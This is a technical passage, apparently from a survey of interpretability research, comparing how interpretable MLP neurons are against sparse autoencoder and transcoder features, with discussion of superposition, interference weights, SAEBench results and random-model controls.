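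New versions of InceptionV1 provide more general evidence. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If networks mix unrelated features because they run out of neurons, changing only the architecture shouldn't have fixed the problem.

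Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. None appeared to save space by combining unrelated things in one neuron. This is strong evidence about image classifiers of this type, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent a far wider range of subjects.

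### Testing descriptions against activations

Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are accurate enough to make predictions. They first traced which earlier units drive each neuron and which later units use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

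Grouping by connections makes it harder to invent a label that covers everything a messy neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups activations by meaning instead. It splits the texts that activate a neuron most strongly into several sets, each with its own concept, and writes a separate explanation for each. These explanations can be more accurate than one vague sentence, but any neuron can be described this way if we allow enough sets, so the number of sets matters as much as the quality of the descriptions.

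In work by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and then wrote its description. A separate judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.

Random texts make this an easy test. A description such as "Christianity" would separate passages about the Gospel of John from most random passages, even if the neuron didn't fire on the other three Gospels. The accuracy would also be less informative for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. The judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 but also flags 4,995 passages where the neuron doesn't fire, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions are correct.

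In a more demanding test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where the neuron was highly active. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the predictions of the model containing it, then substituted the estimated activations. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone in the experiment.

The last qualification means that the 73% is a share of what the best possible replacement could recover. If switching off the neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement could recover 8, a score of 73% would mean recovering 5.84 units, or 58% of the total increase. Still, the test shows that the descriptions capture much of what makes strong activations useful to the model. It doesn't cover weaker activations, and because it replaces one neuron at a time, it doesn't measure how errors would add up if we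 replaced thousands.

The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the texts were new, this is good evidence that a description has identified a real trigger, but it is no evidence that the description is complete. A text full of references to Colorado could activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than anything in the collection without revealing that the neuron sometimes responds to tornadoes.

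### Which texts the neurons are tested on

A neuron that is easy to interpret on ordinary text can behave differently on other text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the Goodfire researchers had used and listed several kinds that would make a harder test, including random words, tokens known to cause strange behavior, attempts to make a model ignore its safety training, and sequences whose rule the model can learn only from the prompt. The post reports no experiments, but the concern is reasonable. Shone and Dunlap note that earlier research found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. People also often most need an explanation of a model's behavior on unusual inputs.

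In mixture-of-experts models, the router also limits which tokens each neuron receives. If a router sent mainly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert would appear specific to numbers, even if it would have responded to many other tokens. inneratom-ai examined this in two such models. The neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, where their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens.

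inneratom-ai then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors, instead of the router. Within these clusters, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity in those two models came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on which token is present, so the router may matter less to the results of Tigges and colleagues.

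## Can a layer carry more concepts than it has columns?

An MLP with 3,072 neurons has 3,072 columns. If it represents more concepts than that, some columns must help represent several concepts, and reading one column at a time can't give each concept its own vector. The main reason to prefer a learned dictionary is that it can have as many vectors as the researcher wants, though an SAE may not find the right ones. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions or neurons, in directions that overlap slightly. Small networks learn to do this in experiments. In language models, the case for superposition is strong in the residual stream and much weaker in the neurons.

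### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored vector is the sum of the active features' directions. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings | After ReLU |
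|---|---|---|---|
| the first | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| the first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature active, the two inactive features each have a reading of −0.5. These false readings are called interference, and ReLU removes them because they are negative. With two features active, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading, so both signals are halved. ReLU can't correct this, since a reading of 0.5 could also come from a single feature at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

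The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, then when one is active, at least one of the other two is also active about 2% of the time. If each is active on half of all inputs, this happens 75% of the time, and the network might perform better if it stored two features at right angles and dropped the third.

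### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. But if we allow a small fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Even random directions overlap only slightly. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Among the roughly 50 million pairs formed by 10,000 random directions, the largest overlap would be only about 0.2.

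Choosing the directions carefully doesn't reduce the overlap much. For m vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, the average squared dot product between different vectors is at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), which is called the Welch bound. For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 1/4, the square of 0.5, so no arrangement has a lower average than the 120-degree one. For 10,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the square root of the bound is 0.035, almost the same as for random directions.

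The number of features active at once affects how reliably we can read them more than the number stored does. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features are active, each with a strength of 1. Their small overlaps with an inactive feature add up like random steps, so the typical interference is about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36. If we counted every reading above 0.5 as an active feature, we would wrongly count about 800 inactive ones. With only 10 features active, the typical interference is 0.11, and we would usually count no inactive features by mistake.

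### What small networks learn

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training finds arrangements like these. Its basic network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and the example in the plane is the case where b is zero. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were zero. When they were never zero, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

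The number of features a model stores also depends on its training settings. In a larger toy model with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay changed this number. Most feature vectors had a length near 1 or 0, meaning the model either stored a feature or dropped it, and it tended to store the more frequent ones.

These experiments show that networks can learn superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the available dimensions. They don't establish that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real networks, and Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the early evidence from image models.

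### Storing features and computing with them

The basic toy model only reconstructs its input, much as the residual stream carries information from one layer to another, whereas an MLP computes new features from old ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition when it has fewer neurons than output features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats representing features and computing with them as separate problems.

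Computing features takes many more neurons than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that about log m neurons can be enough to represent m features. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 3,072 neurons, that limit is on the order of a million features, or hundreds per neuron. This is far below the exponential number that the same neurons could represent.

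*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how features can share neurons. The task is to detect every pair of features that are active together. In a simple version, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If only features A and B are active, a neuron outputs 1 if its subset includes both, and 0 otherwise. A later layer detects the pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets include both A and B.

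If A and C are active instead, that average should be zero. But some of the neurons that read A and B also read C, and those output 1. If each neuron reads 5% of the features, the average is 0.05, which is small enough to ignore unless many such errors add up.

Hänni and colleagues prove that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough to detect all pairs of m features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, that is roughly 100 neurons for 499,500 pairs. Despite the small number of neurons, this seems compatible with Adler and Shavit's limit, which appears to come from counting the weights needed to specify which of many possible functions a network computes. A network that detects every pair doesn't have to store a choice of pairs, so its connections can be random. A model that needs particular pairs, such as a first name with the right surname, does have to store that choice.

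### Does training find it?

Training may not find a solution that can be constructed on paper. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined a toy model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, because its loss was lower than expected if it had computed 50 and ignored the rest. The paper traced the lower loss to an accident of the set-up, in which a noisy residual stream mixed the inputs together in the target outputs. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

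*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) got a different result by changing the loss. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the 100 features perfectly and didn't learn the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, which it could do only by sharing neurons.

The exponent in the loss can determine whether sharing neurons beats ignoring some features. Suppose there are 100 features, ignoring a feature gives an error of 1, and sharing neurons gives every feature an error of 0.8. Ignoring half the features gives a total loss of 50 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. Sharing gives 64 with squared errors but only 41 with fourth powers. So training can find computation in superposition when the loss penalizes large errors heavily enough. Language models train on a different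 loss, −log p, which also penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but we can't tell from that alone which solution they learn.

### The case against superposition in neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer has "superposition-type compression" in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models at or close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons.

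The first is noise. An MLP that reads a compressed residual stream already receives some interference. Its nonlinearity can suppress weak false signals if each neuron has one job, as ReLU does in the plane. But when many circuits share neurons, an active circuit also creates false signals in inactive circuits, and the layer adds these to the stream for later layers to read. *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, which Linsefors co-wrote, found that these false signals were the main source of error in its construction. The construction worked only if each circuit used a small fraction of the neurons.

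The errors can build up with depth. Suppose each of 12 layers leaks 0.1 into an inactive circuit. If the leaks all have the same sign, they add up to a false signal of 1.2, larger than a real signal of 1. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.35.

Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs much more compression than a single MLP does. In the smallest GPT-2, 36,864 neurons share a stream of 768 dimensions, or 48 neuron columns per dimension, and the stream also carries the token embeddings and the output of attention. A single MLP has four neurons for every dimension of the stream and only has to hold the information that layer is processing.

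Error correction could in principle deal with the noise. Hänni and colleagues designed layers that correct errors, and proved that a network of width d with these layers can imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5 through many layers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width 1,000 could imitate a circuit of width about 32,000. Linsefors thinks error correction is probably not worthwhile, since the neurons that do it aren't available for other work. The theorem leaves this question open because it omits the constants that determine whether error correction is worthwhile at the size of a real model.

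### Counting a model's working parts

Linsefors's last reason is a count from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026). The paper's method, VPD, splits a model's weights instead of its activations. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. The column sum does this too, with each input coordinate as the direction read. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so VPD could find more working parts than neurons if that many existed.

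Training optimizes the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. The model must also still work when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. This makes it hard for training to produce many narrow subcomponents that only look useful.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were "alive", meaning that they were needed more than a negligible amount. That is fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons (3,072 in each layer), even though the count includes attention subcomponents. Of the 848 alive in the second layer, 386 belonged to attention and 462 to the MLP's two matrices, compared with 3,072 neurons in that MLP. The total number alive stayed about the same when they allowed anywhere from half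 to four times as many subcomponents.

This is evidence against computation in superposition, because a larger set of parts was available and the method didn't use it. But the decomposition is incomplete. Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. A model trained with about a tenth of the computing power would have a similar loss. A fit of this quality can easily miss parts that matter only for rare facts, which are also the parts most likely to share neurons.

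### More facts than neurons

People who expect computation in superposition often point out that language models store more facts than they have neurons. A model can't keep all of these facts in its token embeddings, because the embedding of "Michael" would have to hold everything about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. The model therefore has to use the context to look up the relevant facts. If each lookup needs its own neuron, it doesn't have enough neurons.

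Linsefors holds that models can store this many facts without superposition, and that the concept has little practical use. Related facts could share a neuron, for example. Suppose a neuron's input row matches the names of Michael Jordan, LeBron James and Stephen Curry, and its column promotes "basketball". The neuron stores three facts but has one easily named function. Its capacity comes from its weights, and each neuron in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. Adler and Shavit likewise conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

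Whether this counts as superposition depends on what we call a feature. A layer of such neurons can compute more features than it has neurons if "Jordan plays basketball" and "Curry plays basketball" are separate features, but not if the only feature is "plays basketball". The definition matters less for someone reading the column, because the neuron has a clear meaning either way.

Facts without natural groups are a harder case. Storing thousands of birthdays might require neurons that respond to arbitrary sets of people, which would be hard to describe. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact's neurons generally represent related concepts, which suggests that arbitrary sets aren't the usual solution, at least for the facts they tested.

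### Clean features, misleading weights

Even if Linsefors is right about neurons, compression in the residual stream causes a separate problem. Researchers call the dot product of one unit's column with a later unit's input row a virtual weight, because it acts as a connection between the two units even though the model never stores it. In the three-feature example, the readings are the virtual weights, and the −0.5s connect unrelated features. Giving each feature a clearer meaning wouldn't make those weights zero.

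A toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread had already produced these accidental connections, known as interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then identified them in a trained transformer. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and tracked the transcoder's error. Because the model has no normalization, they could write every connection among tokens, positions, features and output scores as a fixed virtual weight, for a total of about 331 million.

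The direct path from input tokens to output scores shows why some of these weights must be accidental. It has 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights, or about 16.8 million, but they are all computed from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set each one separately.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight:

- **Effectiveness** estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight.
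- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight does harm.

For a weight w that feeds directly into an output token's score, effectiveness is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the output token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. Suppose the source is active with s = 1. A weight of 5 toward a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores about 0.0001, while a weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.1.

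In one example, the model has reached "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and should predict "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second.

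Both ends of the connection in this example are tokens, so the example doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. That makes it good evidence of superposition in the residual stream, even if transcoders are unreliable. The path doesn't go through any neurons, so the example isn't evidence of superposition in them.

Only some large weights are misleading. A transcoder feature for Chinese text had sensible large weights, toward the bytes that begin Chinese characters, but a feature that responds to the ends of French words had its largest weights toward Arabic script. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were almost all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

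### Too many connections left

If most virtual weights were interference, we could delete them and read the model from the few that remained. Turner and colleagues found that deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But deleting 85% still leaves about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights, far more than the model's 2.9 million parameters.

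The helpful weights aren't a small set either. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. But the researchers estimate that the best 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million connections, would provide 90% of the total helpfulness. This estimate ignores how weights interact when many are removed at once. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might look sparse in different units.

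Interference also affects how we should read a neuron's column. The logit lens's token scores are virtual weights too, so an odd token near the top of a column's list may be a second meaning or an accident like "utions". To tell which, we can check whether the model ever assigns that token a high probability when the neuron is active.

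## Do learned dictionaries beat the layer's own columns?

There is only weak evidence that MLPs represent more concepts than they have columns, so the case for dictionaries depends on how they compare directly with neurons. Dictionary vectors are somewhat easier to describe, mainly because a neuron's weaker activations often don't fit its description. Neurons do about as well for finding the units behind a particular behavior. But the benchmarks for these comparisons have serious flaws and can miss real differences. The comparisons also mostly concern MLPs, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own.

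### What SAEBench measures

Most of the comparisons use a test suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran on more than 200 SAEs. They built it because researchers were judging SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuild activations with few active vectors, and gains on that measure didn't reliably carry over to practical tasks. Its main metrics are:

- **Explained variance** is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.
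- **Sparse probing** checks whether a few units are enough to recognize a concept, such as positive sentiment. It picks the units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on them.
- **Absorption** uses first letters. It rises when the main units for "starts with S" miss some S words and other units respond in their place, so lower is better.
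- **Automated interpretability** measures how well a language model's description of a unit predicts which new texts will activate it.
- **RAVEL** tries to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, it replaces some coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The cause score measures how often the edit works, and the isolation score how often the other facts stay the same.
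- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that relies partly on gender to identify professions. It deletes the units most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the units for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks.

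### Neurons on the same tests

Ye and colleagues evaluated MLP neurons on this suite, using the layer's own columns as the dictionary, and compared them with published SAEs trained on MLP outputs and with transcoders. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons. The SAE and the transcoder each have 16,384 vectors.

| Metric | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Neurons of a random model |
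|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| RAVEL cause | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
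| SCR | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

"Top 10 neurons" means keeping only the ten strongest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. Those ten explain 16% of the variance, so most of the layer's output is spread over the other 9,206 columns. The SAE explains 70%, but it uses about 100 vectors per token, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

In sparse probing, the SAE scores only 0.019 higher than the neurons, and in Llama-3.1-8B only 0.003 higher. The random model, which is untrained, scores less than 0.05 below the SAE. Much of the score must therefore come from units that happen to correlate with a concept, which is likely when there are thousands to choose from.

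The neurons have almost no absorption, but neither does the random model. A low score therefore doesn't show that neurons represent first letters well.

The SAE has a clearer lead in automated interpretability. Most of that lead disappears when we keep only the ten strongest neurons, which suggests that the neurons' weaker activations are the ones that don't fit the descriptions. No method in the table scores as high as a judge that rejected every text would. By Ye and colleagues' account, two of the 14 texts in each test activate the unit, so such a judge would score 0.857.

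The high RAVEL isolation scores for every method are also easy to misread. The cause scores show that the edits almost never worked, and an edit that does nothing leaves all the other facts unchanged. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a cause score of 0.676 for an SAE on the residual stream of the same model. The cause scores here are probably lower because editing one MLP's output doesn't remove the information about Paris that other layers add to the stream.

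The SAE's largest relative lead is on SCR, where it scores about four times as high as the neurons. Ye and colleagues are cautious about this result because SCR can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on the number of units deleted.

### Reading units by hand

One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each unit most.

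| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The transcoder had the most units with some clear pattern, but its lead came mainly from surface patterns, such as a particular word or a mixture of letters and digits. With 50 units per group and one judge, the numbers of conceptual units are too close to rank the groups.

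The judge also guessed each unit's origin and was right for 86% of the ordinary neurons, which it recognized by their small, variable activations rather than their meaning. For the top-ten neurons and the SAE and transcoder units, it was right 13% to 28% of the time, about chance with four options.

This test may underrate neurons. It used only texts with positive activations, but neurons in Gemma's gated MLPs can also have negative activations. A neuron whose meaning was clearest when its activation was negative would have looked meaningless.

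Other studies have found a much larger gap. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 SAE features and 50 neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and judged the neurons significantly less interpretable because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 features and 100 neurons gave the same result.

Studies probably disagree partly because they include different amounts of a neuron's activation range. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how well the texts that activate a unit distinguish it from other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on texts sampled from the whole range. This can't be the full explanation, because *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier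 work in which SAE features scored much better than neurons even when only the most active neurons in a layer counted.

### How many dictionary vectors are neurons?

Most of the transcoder's vectors are not close copies of the MLP's columns, so copying is unlikely to explain the similar scores. Ye and colleagues matched each transcoder vector to its most similar column, and each column to its most similar transcoder vector. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Only 527 pairs had a cosine above 0.9. The best match was below 0.3 for 66% of the transcoder's vectors and 41% of the columns.

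The unmatched transcoder vectors could be useful parts of what several neurons do together, or they could be artifacts of the transcoder. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell which. A person could find a concept in 28% of the unmatched vectors they sampled, but that doesn't show the MLP uses those concepts.

Their method also misses some matches. To copy a gated neuron's negative pole, a transcoder needs a vector with a cosine of −1 to the neuron's column. A search for the highest cosine would miss that column and return a poor match with another.

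Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this by treating the two poles of each neuron as separate units. They also compare what activates the units. A strongly active gated neuron's activation is roughly the product of its gate score and its in score, so the inputs that raise it most match both input rows. They therefore compare the transcoder's encoder row with the sum of the neuron's two input rows for the positive pole, and with their difference for the negative pole. They call a transcoder vector a neuron feature if its encoder row and decoder column both match the same neuron with a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7.

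They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features are rare in early layers, but in late layers they typically account for about half of all activations. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activations rises from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the largest. Neuron features make up only 6% to 37% of the dictionary in the same layers, but they activate more than ten times as often as other vectors. Ye and colleagues studied layer 13 of 26, about where neuron features start to become common, which may be another reason they found so few.

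Neuron features also seem to account for most of the computation that resembles the MLP's. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone also gave 0.3, while all the other vectors together gave only 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features for addition cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

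To find out which vectors a transcoder learns reliably, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted the vectors that had a close match in the other transcoder in the pair.

| Dictionary size | Vectors found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
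| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

They emphasize that most repeatable vectors are neuron features at most sizes, and that a million-vector dictionary finds only about as many repeatable vectors as the layer has neuron poles (20,480). But the last column grows fivefold, so large dictionaries find thousands of repeatable vectors that aren't neurons. These vectors are rarely active, accounting for about 3% of activations in the largest dictionary.

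Many of the remaining vectors may depend on how training started. In one type of transcoder, the encoder rows of vectors that weren't neuron features often stayed close to their random starting directions. Starting the encoder rows at neuron directions instead raised the share of rows with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. So a low overlap with neurons doesn't mean that a good dictionary has to differ from them.

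### Finding the units behind a behavior

In their study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues also compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features. Their score m is the average amount by which the model prefers the right form of the verb to the wrong one. They compute two quantities:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

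m(full) is the ordinary model's score. m(circuit) is the score with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, m(rest) is the score with the circuit's units fixed instead, and m(none) is the score with all units fixed. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose the full model scores 5 and the model with no working units scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If everything except the circuit scores 1.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. If everything except the circuit scored 4 instead, completeness would be 0.75, which would suggest that other units can do most of what the circuit does.

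Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the activations before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller, which removed much of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

Ranking units with RelP instead of Integrated Gradients closed the rest of the gap. With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP simplifies the model's nonlinear steps in much the same way as the R-lens, and it needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfect on both measures. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help the SAEs on the residual stream.

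So on this task, much of the dictionaries' apparent advantage came from the choice of baseline and ranking method. But the task is narrow, and Arora and colleagues also used a less artificial one, a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already used cross-layer transcoders to trace this reasoning in a different model.

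For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including neurons for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". The groups matched those in the Anthropic study. Strengthening or reversing a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

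These experiments show that some neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest. They provide much less evidence about the other 234, because the researchers chose the 23 partly for being easy to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders can still be better for tracing circuits. With 10 to 100 active units per token, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection accounted for more of the model's computation than the same number of neurons did, but transcoders with a TopK encoder didn't.

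### Replacing an MLP with a few units

Another way to compare units is to replace an MLP with them and measure how well the model's predictions are preserved. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons in each layer gave poor predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski multiplied the neurons' summed output by one trained matrix, the predictions became closer to the original model's than those made with a transcoder, even though the transcoder still reconstructed the MLP's output much more accurately.

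Part of a transcoder's better reconstruction therefore makes little difference to what the model predicts. But the comparison favors the neurons, because the extra matrix was trained partly to match the model's predictions, while a transcoder is normally trained only to match the MLP's output. The corrected model also keeps the MLP's own coefficients but replaces each neuron's column w with Rw, where R is the trained matrix.

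### SAEs against transcoders

Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders with the same number of vectors and the same number of active ones. In one test of the feature descriptions, a language model judged whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated a given feature. For Pythia-160M, it was right 74.6% of the time for SAE features and 85.4% for transcoder features. However, replacing the MLP with the transcoder raised Pythia's loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE's 1.10%.

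They fixed this by giving the transcoder a second path, a single matrix that maps the MLP's input straight to its output. This "skip transcoder" raised the loss by only 0.73% and scored 86.4% on the description test. In Gemma 2 2B, it scored 84.6%, compared with 80.5% for the SAE, and raised the loss a third as much as the SAE did. The two methods had similar results on sparse probing and absorption.

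The skip path isn't sparse and contributes to the output on every token, so the active units no longer account for everything the transcoder produces. These figures don't reflect that drawback.

An experiment in which the correct columns are known also favors transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP keeps only its strongest activations, so each output is a sum of a few columns. With as many dictionary vectors as the MLP has neurons, an SAE could in principle learn exactly those columns. Transcoders still did better than SAEs on every metric, at both sparsity levels and with each type of sparsity rule. A transcoder has to predict from the MLP's input which columns the MLP will use, and this seems to help it find the right ones.

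### Random models and random vectors

A test of interpretability should give a poor score to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the models' weights, in most versions keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix. In the larger models, descriptions of the SAE features often predicted activations about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in their one-layer model.

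A random network can produce describable features because it still turns the same token into similar vectors each time. An SAE can then learn a vector for that token, and "responds to the word 'return'" is an easy description to write and check. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the descriptions were barely better than chance.

The scores didn't reflect how the features differed between the random and trained models. Each feature in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things.

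So a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. It also doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find only simple token detectors, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. The same caution applies to neurons, because in Ye and colleagues' comparison the random model's neurons scored only 0.031 lower than the trained model's.

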